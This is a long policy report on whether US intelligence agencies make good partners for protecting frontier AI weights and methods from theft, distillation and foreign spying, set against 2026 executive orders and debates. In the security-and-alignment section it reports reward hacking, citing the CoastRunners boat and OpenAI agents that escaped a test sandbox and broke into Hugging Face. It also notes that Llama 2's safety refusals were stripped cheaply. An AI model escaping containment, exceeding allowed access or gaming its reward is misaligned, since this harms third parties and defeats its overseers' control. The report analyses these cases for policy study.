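# Intelligence agencies as partners for securing frontier AI against theft and foreign threats

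## The agencies, the companies and what could be stolen

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The American companies that come up most often in disputes over theft are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their customers include the US military and intelligence agencies. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), writes with Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Washington is a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

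The American intelligence agencies, known together as the intelligence community, therefore both buy AI from these companies and offer to help keep it out of foreign hands. Orders that President Trump signed in June 2026 expanded both roles. How much the help is worth depends on what there is to protect, and the most valuable single item is the file containing a model's weights.

### Model weights

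A large AI model is a long series of calculations. It converts words into numbers, combines them with a vast store of other numbers, and converts the result back into words. The stored numbers, called model weights, stay the same from one use to the next. They start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough rounds, the weights hold nearly everything the model can do.

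Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cites training estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent for about 750 words. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief needs computers and the model's architecture, meaning the layout that fixes how the numbers combine, which they may be able to work out from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the company's monitoring or restrictions on use, and the thief can train it further for their own purposes.

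Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, but a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and fit on a portable drive. Copying it would take a little over two hours and ten minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second line, which many offices have, or about thirteen minutes on a ten-gigabit line. Storing each weight in two bytes would double these times.

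The size also helps the defender. A terabyte leaving a data centre is conspicuous traffic, and RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to spot and stop. A thief can make the traffic less noticeable by copying the file slowly, but at one megabit a second a terabyte takes about 93 days, and someone may notice at any point in that time.

What makes the loss serious is that nobody can undo it. The original stays where it was, so the company may not know for a while that anything has happened, and once copies are circulating no one can call them back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked for good; its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. (Some companies publish their weights on purpose. After that there is no point in guarding any particular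 copy, so the question of theft arises only for models whose makers keep the weights to themselves.)

### Methods, people and distillation

A company's know-how is a different kind of target, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper: how to lay out a model, clean the training data, improve a model after its main training, and run it on fewer chips. According to figures it cites, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is close to a threefold gain each year without any extra chips.

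This knowledge leaks more easily than weights do. Weights can sit on a few locked-down servers, whereas a training method exists in code, internal documents and chat messages, on screens, and in the heads of everyone who works with it. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Twenty experts whom the RAND team consulted rated human routes like these, including staff carelessness, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Their ratings are judgements about what could happen, and the team did not set out to count actual thefts.

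The two kinds of loss also differ in what the thief gains. A stolen weight file gives him one working model immediately, while a stolen method gives him nothing to run but can be used in every model he builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this makes some methods worth more than any single model, though only someone who already has the chips, data and engineers can exploit them. A criminal gang would prefer the weights, but a large state with its own AI industry might well prefer the method. The best source of methods is often a person who knows them.

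Distillation lets a developer copy some of the abilities of another, usually stronger, model without breaking in or seeing its weights. The developer sends that model a great many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This is an ordinary practice. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and that academics distil company models for research.

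The dispute is over distilling models at scale against the owner's terms of use. Anthropic alleges, Fox News reported, that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, not far from what a busy honest customer might send. In April 2026 the White House took up the complaint. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign firms release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

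The intelligence agencies followed on September 8, when the NSA issued a joint advisory with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend networks outside the military. They named six Chinese companies and said that one of them, Moonshot AI, had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, as reported in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. The agencies advised American developers to build better detection, alter the responses that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence with one another, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*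 (2026).

All these figures come from the accusers, and they aren't enough on their own to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. Still, the advisory is a fair example of what spy agencies can offer here. Each company sees only its own traffic, but an agency with information from several companies and from inside China can combine the evidence.

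### Who does what

President Truman founded the NSA in 1952. It belongs to the Defense Department, and its main work is signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and getting into other countries' computer systems to gather intelligence. It also protects classified and military networks from intruders. TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?* says the agency's mathematicians do both jobs by designing codes for the United States and looking for weaknesses in its adversaries' codes. Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* estimates that the agency employs more than 30,000 people, more than the CIA. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands the military's Cyber Command. Officials who spoke anonymously for the same article said he planned to set up five new organisations inside the agency from October 2026, including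 one for AI and one for China.

The part of the NSA that deals most directly with AI companies is its AI Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced in 2023. The decision followed an internal study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *NSA AI Security Center*. (Sabotage here means tampering with a model or its training data so that the owner can no longer trust it.) Nakasone wanted the center to work with industry, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. In remarks published by the Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, said in 2024 that AI security was one area where the NSA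 could provide value, both by protecting intellectual property and by defending models so that they are used properly.

In autumn 2026 the NSA renamed the office, and the agency's page about it is now titled NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The NSA says there that the centre serves national security systems (the government's classified and military networks) and the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the US military). It describes AI developers as partners. A developer with Pentagon contracts is both a partner and part of the defense industrial base, so it has a stronger claim on the centre's time than one without them.

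The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) works mainly through human sources its officers recruit abroad, such as officials or engineers who will pass on secrets. A well-placed source might reveal that a foreign service is targeting a company and what it wants, but the agency has little to teach the company about securing its servers.

Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to sit above these agencies and coordinate their work. It also produces joint assessments that give the agencies' common view of a question and any dissents. The NSA's director answers to both the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

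The FBI has the main responsibility for counterintelligence inside the United States, which means finding and stopping foreign spying, including spying by a company's own employees. It is a police force as well as an intelligence agency, and its agents can make arrests, which the NSA's cannot. The law restricts what the NSA and the CIA may do on American soil, and those limits affect any partnership with a company in California.

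The split affects practical matters such as whom to call. In August 2026, American agencies warned of a China-linked hacking group that they call QTFY. They told victims to report suspicious activity to the FBI and gave a separate contact for the NSA's own clients (American Hospital Association, *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory*, 2026). On that pattern, an AI company that found an intruder would call the FBI first and might hear from the NSA later.

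The United States also shares signals intelligence closely with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, its partners in the Five Eyes.

### Security and alignment

The dangers described so far come from people, such as a hacker, a bribed engineer or a rival with 24,000 accounts. Protecting an AI system from them is called security. Even if no one attacks, an AI system may pursue aims that its developers or users did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment, and the work of making systems do what people intend is called alignment.

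The standard example of reward hacking comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent on a racing game, *CoastRunners*, and used the game's points to measure how well it raced. Alex Colville recalls in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Nobody had hacked the agent or the game. The researchers had rewarded points when they wanted a finished race.

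Better security would not have helped with the boat. A company could also train a model to behave exactly as intended, only for someone to steal the weights and retrain it to do something else. An organisation can therefore be excellent at either security or training and have little to offer on the other.

The two problems do overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Colville notes that OpenAI traced the behaviour mainly to reward hacking. Methods for catching intruders apply to AI agents as well as people, but they do not explain why the agents attacked the site or how to train agents that would not.

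Official descriptions of AI security can be read as either including misalignment or leaving it out. The NSA defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which could cover misalignment, since a misaligned model does the wrong thing. But the agency then describes the work as protecting training data, models and their abilities from digital attacks, theft and damage, which leaves misalignment out. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security goes somewhat further, at least for systems that the government buys. Nguyen reads it as requiring those systems to stay steerable, and controllable when they drift.

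The main question is whether the NSA, the ODNI and the CIA are good partners for people who want advanced AI to be safe. One plausible answer, tested throughout this report, is that secrecy and a focus on foreign threats make these agencies strong partners on security and poor ones on misalignment. The orders of June 2026 come first because they determine what the agencies must now do, followed by the three main positions on working with the agencies. The report then covers the issues on which those positions differ: the protection of weights, counterintelligence, the NSA's double mission, domestic law, the agencies' role as customers, their judgement of foreign AI, misalignment and public trust. The final comparison of ways to structure a partnership and the verdict on the claim depend on all of these.

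## What US agencies have been ordered to do with AI companies

President Trump set out the agencies' current duties in an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, and a memorandum signed on June 5. The order deals with AI models that are unusually good at hacking. The memorandum covers nearly everything else that the military and the intelligence agencies do with AI, including the help they offer to the companies that build it. Both documents give instructions to officials and do not order AI companies to hand anything over, though a company that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse a request.

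### Testing models for hacking ability

Section 3 of the June 2 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to build a testing programme. They had to write a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

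The steps after that are voluntary for the developer. A company may ask officials whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners. These are organisations that receive a model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, and the public may get it later. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release. Trump also specified that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

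The benchmark measures only how well a model can hack, so whether the model obeys its users or deceives its developers does not affect whether it meets the threshold. Assigning the test to the NSA makes sense because its staff break into foreign computer systems and can judge a model's attempts better than almost anyone.

The departments met their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review such models before release, but objects that nobody outside can see the rules. She points out that export-control officials have for decades published clear thresholds, such as the length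 of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods secret, and says they could do the same for AI. She also doubts that the arrangement was very voluntary. While officials were designing it, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI put its GPT-5.6 model through a restricted two-week rollout.

A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* was less worried about the secrecy. He argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the programme's practical use is to give the government early notice of new abilities in attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to hide the results but a weaker reason to hide the general criteria, which a company needs to guess whether a model is worth submitting.

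The NSA's ambitions go beyond testing. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers or testing it for security. His remarks therefore don't establish that the 30-day programme was running, and they don't separate the NSA's role in testing models from its wish to use them.

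The White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That leaves closed models that American companies choose to submit. The agencies have to learn about Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, by other means.

Trump also gave the NSA a role in fixing software flaws. Under section 2(d), the Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. Its members coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The NSA's role is more awkward than CISA's because the NSA also collects flaws for use in spying.

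### Help for companies and collection on foreign AI

The memorandum of June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is the source of the offer of protection. In section 4(c) Trump told the secretaries of defense and energy, the DNI and the NSA Director, acting through the AI Security Center, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The aim is to secure the country's most advanced AI, and the text singles out malicious distillation. Officials may offer:

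- threat intelligence, meaning what they know about attackers and their methods;
- joint red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone;
- better physical and digital security for data centers;
- technical support similar to what the defense industrial base receives.

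The agencies "shall" develop partnerships that "may" include the items on the list, so an official could comply by sharing a few threat reports without ever sending anyone to inspect a data center. Trump also made the whole memorandum subject to available funds, so the more expensive kinds of help depend on what Congress has funded or will agree to fund.

The CIA and FBI directors both received the memorandum, but section 4(c) does not list either among the officials who must build the partnerships. The omission makes little difference for the CIA. It is stranger for the FBI, which leads on counterintelligence inside the United States, because the partnerships are meant to cover personnel vetting. The DNI can bring in the FBI, and the agencies have a general instruction to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable". Still, a company that suspects an employee can't assume that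 the officials offering it a partnership are the ones who would investigate.

All six forms of help suit a company that fears thieves or saboteurs. Some could also be useful against misalignment, since a red team can look for a model's own bad behaviour as well as for ways to break in. But the memorandum's definitions suggest the narrower use. It defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the usual formula in computer security. Two other terms are closer to misalignment. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must give priority to research on both, but "in fulfillment of mission requirements", which ties the research to systems that soldiers and analysts will use. The research might produce methods that help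 everyone, but Trump did not ask the agencies to share such methods with the companies as part of the security partnerships.

Section 4(e) requires the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, from chips and data centers to finished applications. It also covers foreign AI governance and policies, so a Chinese rule on how companies must test their models could fall within it. The secretary of state must plan how to share the findings with allies. Section 4(e) has no deadline.

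The 120-day deadline for the partnerships was October 3. The distillation advisory of September 8 is the kind of shared threat intelligence that section 4(c) describes, although agencies also issue advisories without presidential memoranda. Kosiba's conversations with companies are evidence of effort, but not of a working partnership. Two documents were also due on October 3: a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI, and a set of standard testing methods. The agencies had to send both to White House officials for review before publication, so an outsider who found neither in early October could not have concluded that the agencies were late.

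Trump's memorandum rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 and the guidance that officials had written under it. The title of Biden's memorandum, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* reproduces in full, ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", while Trump's is titled "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first, and Trump himself complains in the memorandum that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy.

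The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the new memorandum's promises on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Those promises include a ban on unlawful surveillance and a rule that agency heads remain accountable for how their staff use AI. How much protection they give depends on the policies agencies write to carry them out, and part of the memorandum is a classified annex.

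The next president could withdraw section 4(c) as easily as Biden's memorandum was withdrawn, which is a risk for any company deciding how far to rely on government help.

### The AI Security Center and its legal footing

The NSA center that must deliver most of this help began when Nakasone consolidated AI security work the agency already did, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. It sits inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in the Washington area. The NSA says the center's three tenets are to detect and counter AI vulnerabilities, to advance partnerships with industry and experts, and to develop, evaluate and promote best practices for security.

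One public product is the April 2024 guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a security vendor, describes it as a joint Defense Department and NSA document with baseline security practices, and warns that officials may revise it because it predates the June memorandum. Such a guide helps organisations that are installing AI systems, but a frontier developer facing a foreign intelligence service needs advice about its own network and attackers, which the center would have to give in private. Published guidance is therefore a poor measure of how much the center has done for such companies.

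The new name comes from Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence" and told the executive branch to use the term in official documents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, but in the names of US offices it now means AI of any kind.

Section 6601 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the NSA Director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Because Congress set this duty in law, a president can't cancel it alone. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the Director must also identify vulnerabilities, work with outside organisations, and publish and update the guidance, in classified or unclassified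 form. The duty is narrower than the one in section 4(c), and it does not require the NSA to vet staff or guard data centers.

Some members of the House wanted something more specific, an "AI Security Playbook". A House intelligence bill had a section of that name, and a separate bill, H.R. 3919, would have had the AI Security Center write the playbook. According to Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, H.R. 3919 covered systems that match or exceed human experts in fields such as biological weapons and hacking, or that show critical abilities in autonomy, persuasion or self-improvement. People who worry about misalignment worry about much the same abilities, but the bill dealt with what would happen if someone stole such a system, not with what the system might do while its developer still had it.

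More orders may follow from a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported on May 20, though it is still only a proposal. The reported version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on additional functions and requirements for the center. Another section would permit the NSA Director to correlate, evaluate and disseminate intelligence related to national security, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

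### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence since August, in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. His new duties include dealing with AI companies, consumers and religious groups, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

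Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them heads an intelligence agency. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

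The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and must deliver its recommendations within 120 days, which is February 1, 2027 if counted from October 4. At the first meeting, on October 15, the White House described the group as formally established for 120 days, which could move the deadline to February 12. Under its charter, the force is to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and possible harm from overregulation, and consider whether companies should be legally required to report security incidents.

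"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. That fits his other job of watching foreign rivals, and someone who mainly feared misaligned AI would probably have named a different risk. But he has also been blunt with the companies about AI products that hack websites, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

At its first meeting, the force divided its work among committees. Michael leads one on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The force also commissioned a presidential council of science advisers, led by Sacks, to study risks. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) on RedState,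 a conservative site. "Model control" sounds close to alignment, and the study is the likeliest place for the force to take up that problem. The council is better suited to it than an intelligence agency.

Clayton shares responsibility for offering the companies help under section 4(c), but he will also recommend how the government should regulate them. A security chief who tells the DNI's staff that her company's weights are badly protected might get help, but she might also give them an argument for a new rule. That could make companies more careful about what they admit, and threat sharing works badly when companies hold back. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

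Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any enforcement. The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to the National Law Review, its tasks include organising criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, preventing overlap between investigations, recommending priorities, writing guidance for prosecutors and acting as the department's contact with Clayton's force. The memorandum lists foreign states first among the actors whose misuse of AI concerns the department, ahead of criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force includes representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division, which gives the investigators missing from section 4(c) a formal link to the DNI.

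If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. According to a National Law Review analysis of the memorandum, this could slow cases. When model weights are stolen, speed matters most in the first hours, and a notice sent to Washington at that stage would do harm unless it was very quick.

On December 3 administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and agreed on dates for carrying out the White House accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to set up its own monitoring team and engage an outside auditor, which it chooses and pays, to check that its models are safe. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for internal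 controls are due, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls should monitor the models' alignment and make sure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

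## Three positions on working with the agencies

People who want advanced AI to be safe take roughly three positions on the agencies. Some want a close partnership because they think no company can keep out a determined state on its own. Others would keep the agencies at a distance because they also spy, keep secrets, buy AI systems and treat AI as a race. A middle group would accept the agencies' help against thieves and foreign spies but have someone else test how models behave. Hardly anyone holds one of these views in a pure form. For example, one man who wants the government heavily involved has also given some of the sharpest warnings about government control.

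### The case for a close partnership

The best-known version is by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group that studied how to keep future AI under control. In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* he predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he complains that the companies building it guard their secrets about as well as an ordinary startup. With some help from other writers, his argument runs:

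1. AI companies hold weights and methods that a rival state could copy and use.
2. Foreign intelligence services, above all China's, will make a very large effort to get them.
3. No company can withstand that effort without the government.
4. The intelligence agencies have much of the skill that the companies lack.
5. If a rival steals the lead, less time remains for making powerful AI safe.

People who care about safety should therefore want the agencies closely involved.

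Few people dispute the threat. Clayton told CNBC in October 2026 that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both a reality (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). A commentator in War on the Rocks thinks it very likely that Chinese services are already targeting American AI labs. How hard they are trying is more debatable. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders did not yet believe in AGI and had not begun their most extreme efforts. He also thought companies could probably fend off ordinary commercial spying on their own if they made the effort. He claimed they would need the government later, when a foreign state makes AI its first priority.

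For that later stage he relies on a single unnamed security expert, who estimated that China would probably still get the weights even after a crash programme by the companies, and that getting the odds below ten percent would take "more or less, a government project". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, gives a reason that is easier to check. In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he guesses that security against the most capable states would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid would fall behind competitors that didn't. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a 10% slowdown hurts one company against its rivals but does the country little harm if every company accepts it. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety plans, expects them to abandon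 costly security plans.

Congress or a civilian regulator could address the incentive problem by requiring every company to spend the money, so that problem isn't a reason to involve spy agencies in particular. The stronger reason to involve the NSA is its skill in attack. Ladish thinks the best defenders work at technology companies and the best attackers work for governments. A company can't know whether it would hold off a foreign service until someone equally good has tried to break in, and ordinary testers may not do what spies do, such as planting an agent on the staff. Governments also know how to screen people, while hiring laws limit what a private employer can ask. RAND's study of weight security is often cited in support of involving the agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) summarizes the study as finding that preventing theft by motivated states "may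 be impossible without government assistance", which is a more cautious claim than Aschenbrenner's.

The companies have asked for less than he wants. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels with the intelligence community, faster security clearances for its industry, and a higher priority for intelligence on foreign AI. Trump's June 2026 memorandum contains closely similar provisions on channels and intelligence priorities. In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI asked for faster sharing of information about attackers and their methods, and for a government-led hub where companies could exchange warnings in real time. It said it was doing its own work on insider risk. The government could grant all of these requests without any NSA officer entering a company's offices.

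Others want officials to learn more about the companies as well. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an article in The Cipher Brief, focuses on models that companies use internally and may never release. It warns that if officials don't know what these models can do, Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about American AI than the American government does. The most far-reaching proposals are for a state project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program to build AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing supply chains could bring Chinese sabotage tools into even a state project's data centers.

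Premise 3 carries most of the weight. If companies could keep out a determined state by hiring well and spending enough, the agencies would be useful but not necessary. The obvious evidence against it would be a company that withstood a serious attack by people of state-level skill. Unfortunately, only a state can supply the attackers, so a company would need an intelligence agency's help to prove that it doesn't need an intelligence agency. (The test could come from an allied country's service.)

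A long period without any known theft would not change Ladish's mind. He notes that leaked NSA records list many targets whose compromise never became public, and he expected in 2024 that thieves had already taken weights. Aschenbrenner forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Outsiders can't check this forecast, because a leaked method may leave no trace. The distillation that the agencies alleged in September 2026 doesn't settle whether he was right, since distillers don't need a company's unpublished methods. Ladish is more open to correction on how long the necessary research would take. He cites a RAND estimate of up to five years and invites his audience to prove it wrong.

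### How theft could shorten the time for safety work

Premise 5 is why theft matters to people who worry about misalignment, and not only to shareholders and generals. Aschenbrenner treats a lead as time the leader can use. Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and wants to spend S months testing and repairing a system before building a stronger one. It stays ahead only if S is smaller than L. A theft cuts L to roughly the time the thief needs to get the stolen model working and start improving it, and then almost any S is too large.

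He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. The longer lead could allow, for example, an extra six months of alignment research at the critical moment. He most fears a theft just before what he calls an intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. A thief who copied the automated researchers could start the same process at once, even from far behind. He expects that China would then skip precautions and that the United States would feel forced to skip them too.

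The reasoning is sound only if the lead is long enough to be worth protecting. The Cipher Brief's 2025 article cited expert estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind. A six-month pause would use up most of that lead without any theft. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* was written by a staff member at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It argues that if AGI comes soon, other Western groups and perhaps Chinese ones will probably build it within a year of the first, even if the leading company is secure against theft. OpenAI says that AI with advanced hacking ability will almost certainly spread around the world, and describes the democracies' lead as temporary.

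The leader must also be willing to use its lead to make time for safety work. Aschenbrenner mostly assumes this instead of arguing for it, and it is the weakest step in his reasoning.

A lead over China is also of limited use to a company whose nearest rival is American. If that rival is a month behind, the company has only a month to spare for safety work, however far behind China is. Safety teams could use the country's full lead only if something bound all the American companies, such as a common rule or a government project. Officials may not want to use the lead this way. By October 2026, some industry leaders were suggesting a slower pace after a series of break-ins by AI agents. In the CNBC interview that Frudd reported, Clayton said of foreign rivals, "We need to stay ahead of them."

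*Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that strict security would also slow safety research, perhaps more than other AI research, but argues that the slowdown is worth accepting. The most promising safety work, according to the paper, consists largely of prodding the most capable model available to see how it responds, which requires giving many people access to it. Tight security means fewer people, more approvals, limits on what data can leave the system, and fewer colleagues to talk to. As a hypothetical example, if security halved the speed of safety work, a twelve-month lead would still allow six months' worth of it, compared with two months' worth in a two-month lead without the restrictions. The advantage shrinks if security also slows the leader's other research and lets rivals catch up.

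Ladish's second argument is that someone under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it. Plans for keeping a powerful model under control need a cautious operator, and a thief can discard them. The thief can also remove the model's trained refusals, as Ladish's group did to Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model, for a few hundred dollars. This argument holds even if American companies would waste their lead, so it is the better reason for someone worried about misalignment to care about theft. It is weaker when the thief has plenty to lose. The Apollo paper points out that a leading state would have its own reasons to guard a stolen copy, including keeping it from terrorists.

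All of this is less urgent if AGI is far away. The lawyer and writer Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's claims that it is imminent rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny, but he wrote that in August 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evidence that progress had stalled would still be the most direct way to weaken the argument from time.

### The case for distance

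Critics of a partnership start from the agencies' other work. No single writer makes the whole argument, but together they support something like this:

1. The agencies' main work is spying, and they want AI for it.
2. They work in secret, so outsiders can't check whether they keep to their limits.
3. They are customers of the companies they offer to protect.
4. They treat AI as a contest with foreign rivals, which makes it harder to slow down or cooperate.
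5. A company that depends on them for protection will find it hard to refuse them anything else.

Whatever the agencies add against theft, on this view, costs too much.

EPIC supplies much of the material for the first two premises. The Biden-era framework on AI in national security banned certain uses, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC complains that Trump issued the June 2026 memorandum without replacing that framework with a comparable one. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the protections also cover noncitizens. These objections concern how the agencies use AI, not whether the NSA should help guard a data center. An opponent of partnership has to add that a company can't easily work with the NSA's defenders while having nothing to do with its spies.

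The secrecy also affects the companies, because the criteria for a covered frontier model are classified. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray add that the public cannot comment on the criteria, and that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 lawmakers attacked the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc" while officials and companies were working on safety measures in secret.

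The commercial ties run in both directions. Anthropic asked for protection and, in the same submission, asked the Defense Department and the intelligence community to buy AI faster, as Just Security noted in its comparison of industry proposals. Nakasone, who announced the AI Security Center while he was NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, and The Washington Times (2025) described him as a facilitator for cooperation between spies and AI makers. These ties don't prove that anyone has behaved badly, but the people negotiating a security partnership may also be negotiating a sale, and the company will have the sale in mind when it decides what to refuse.

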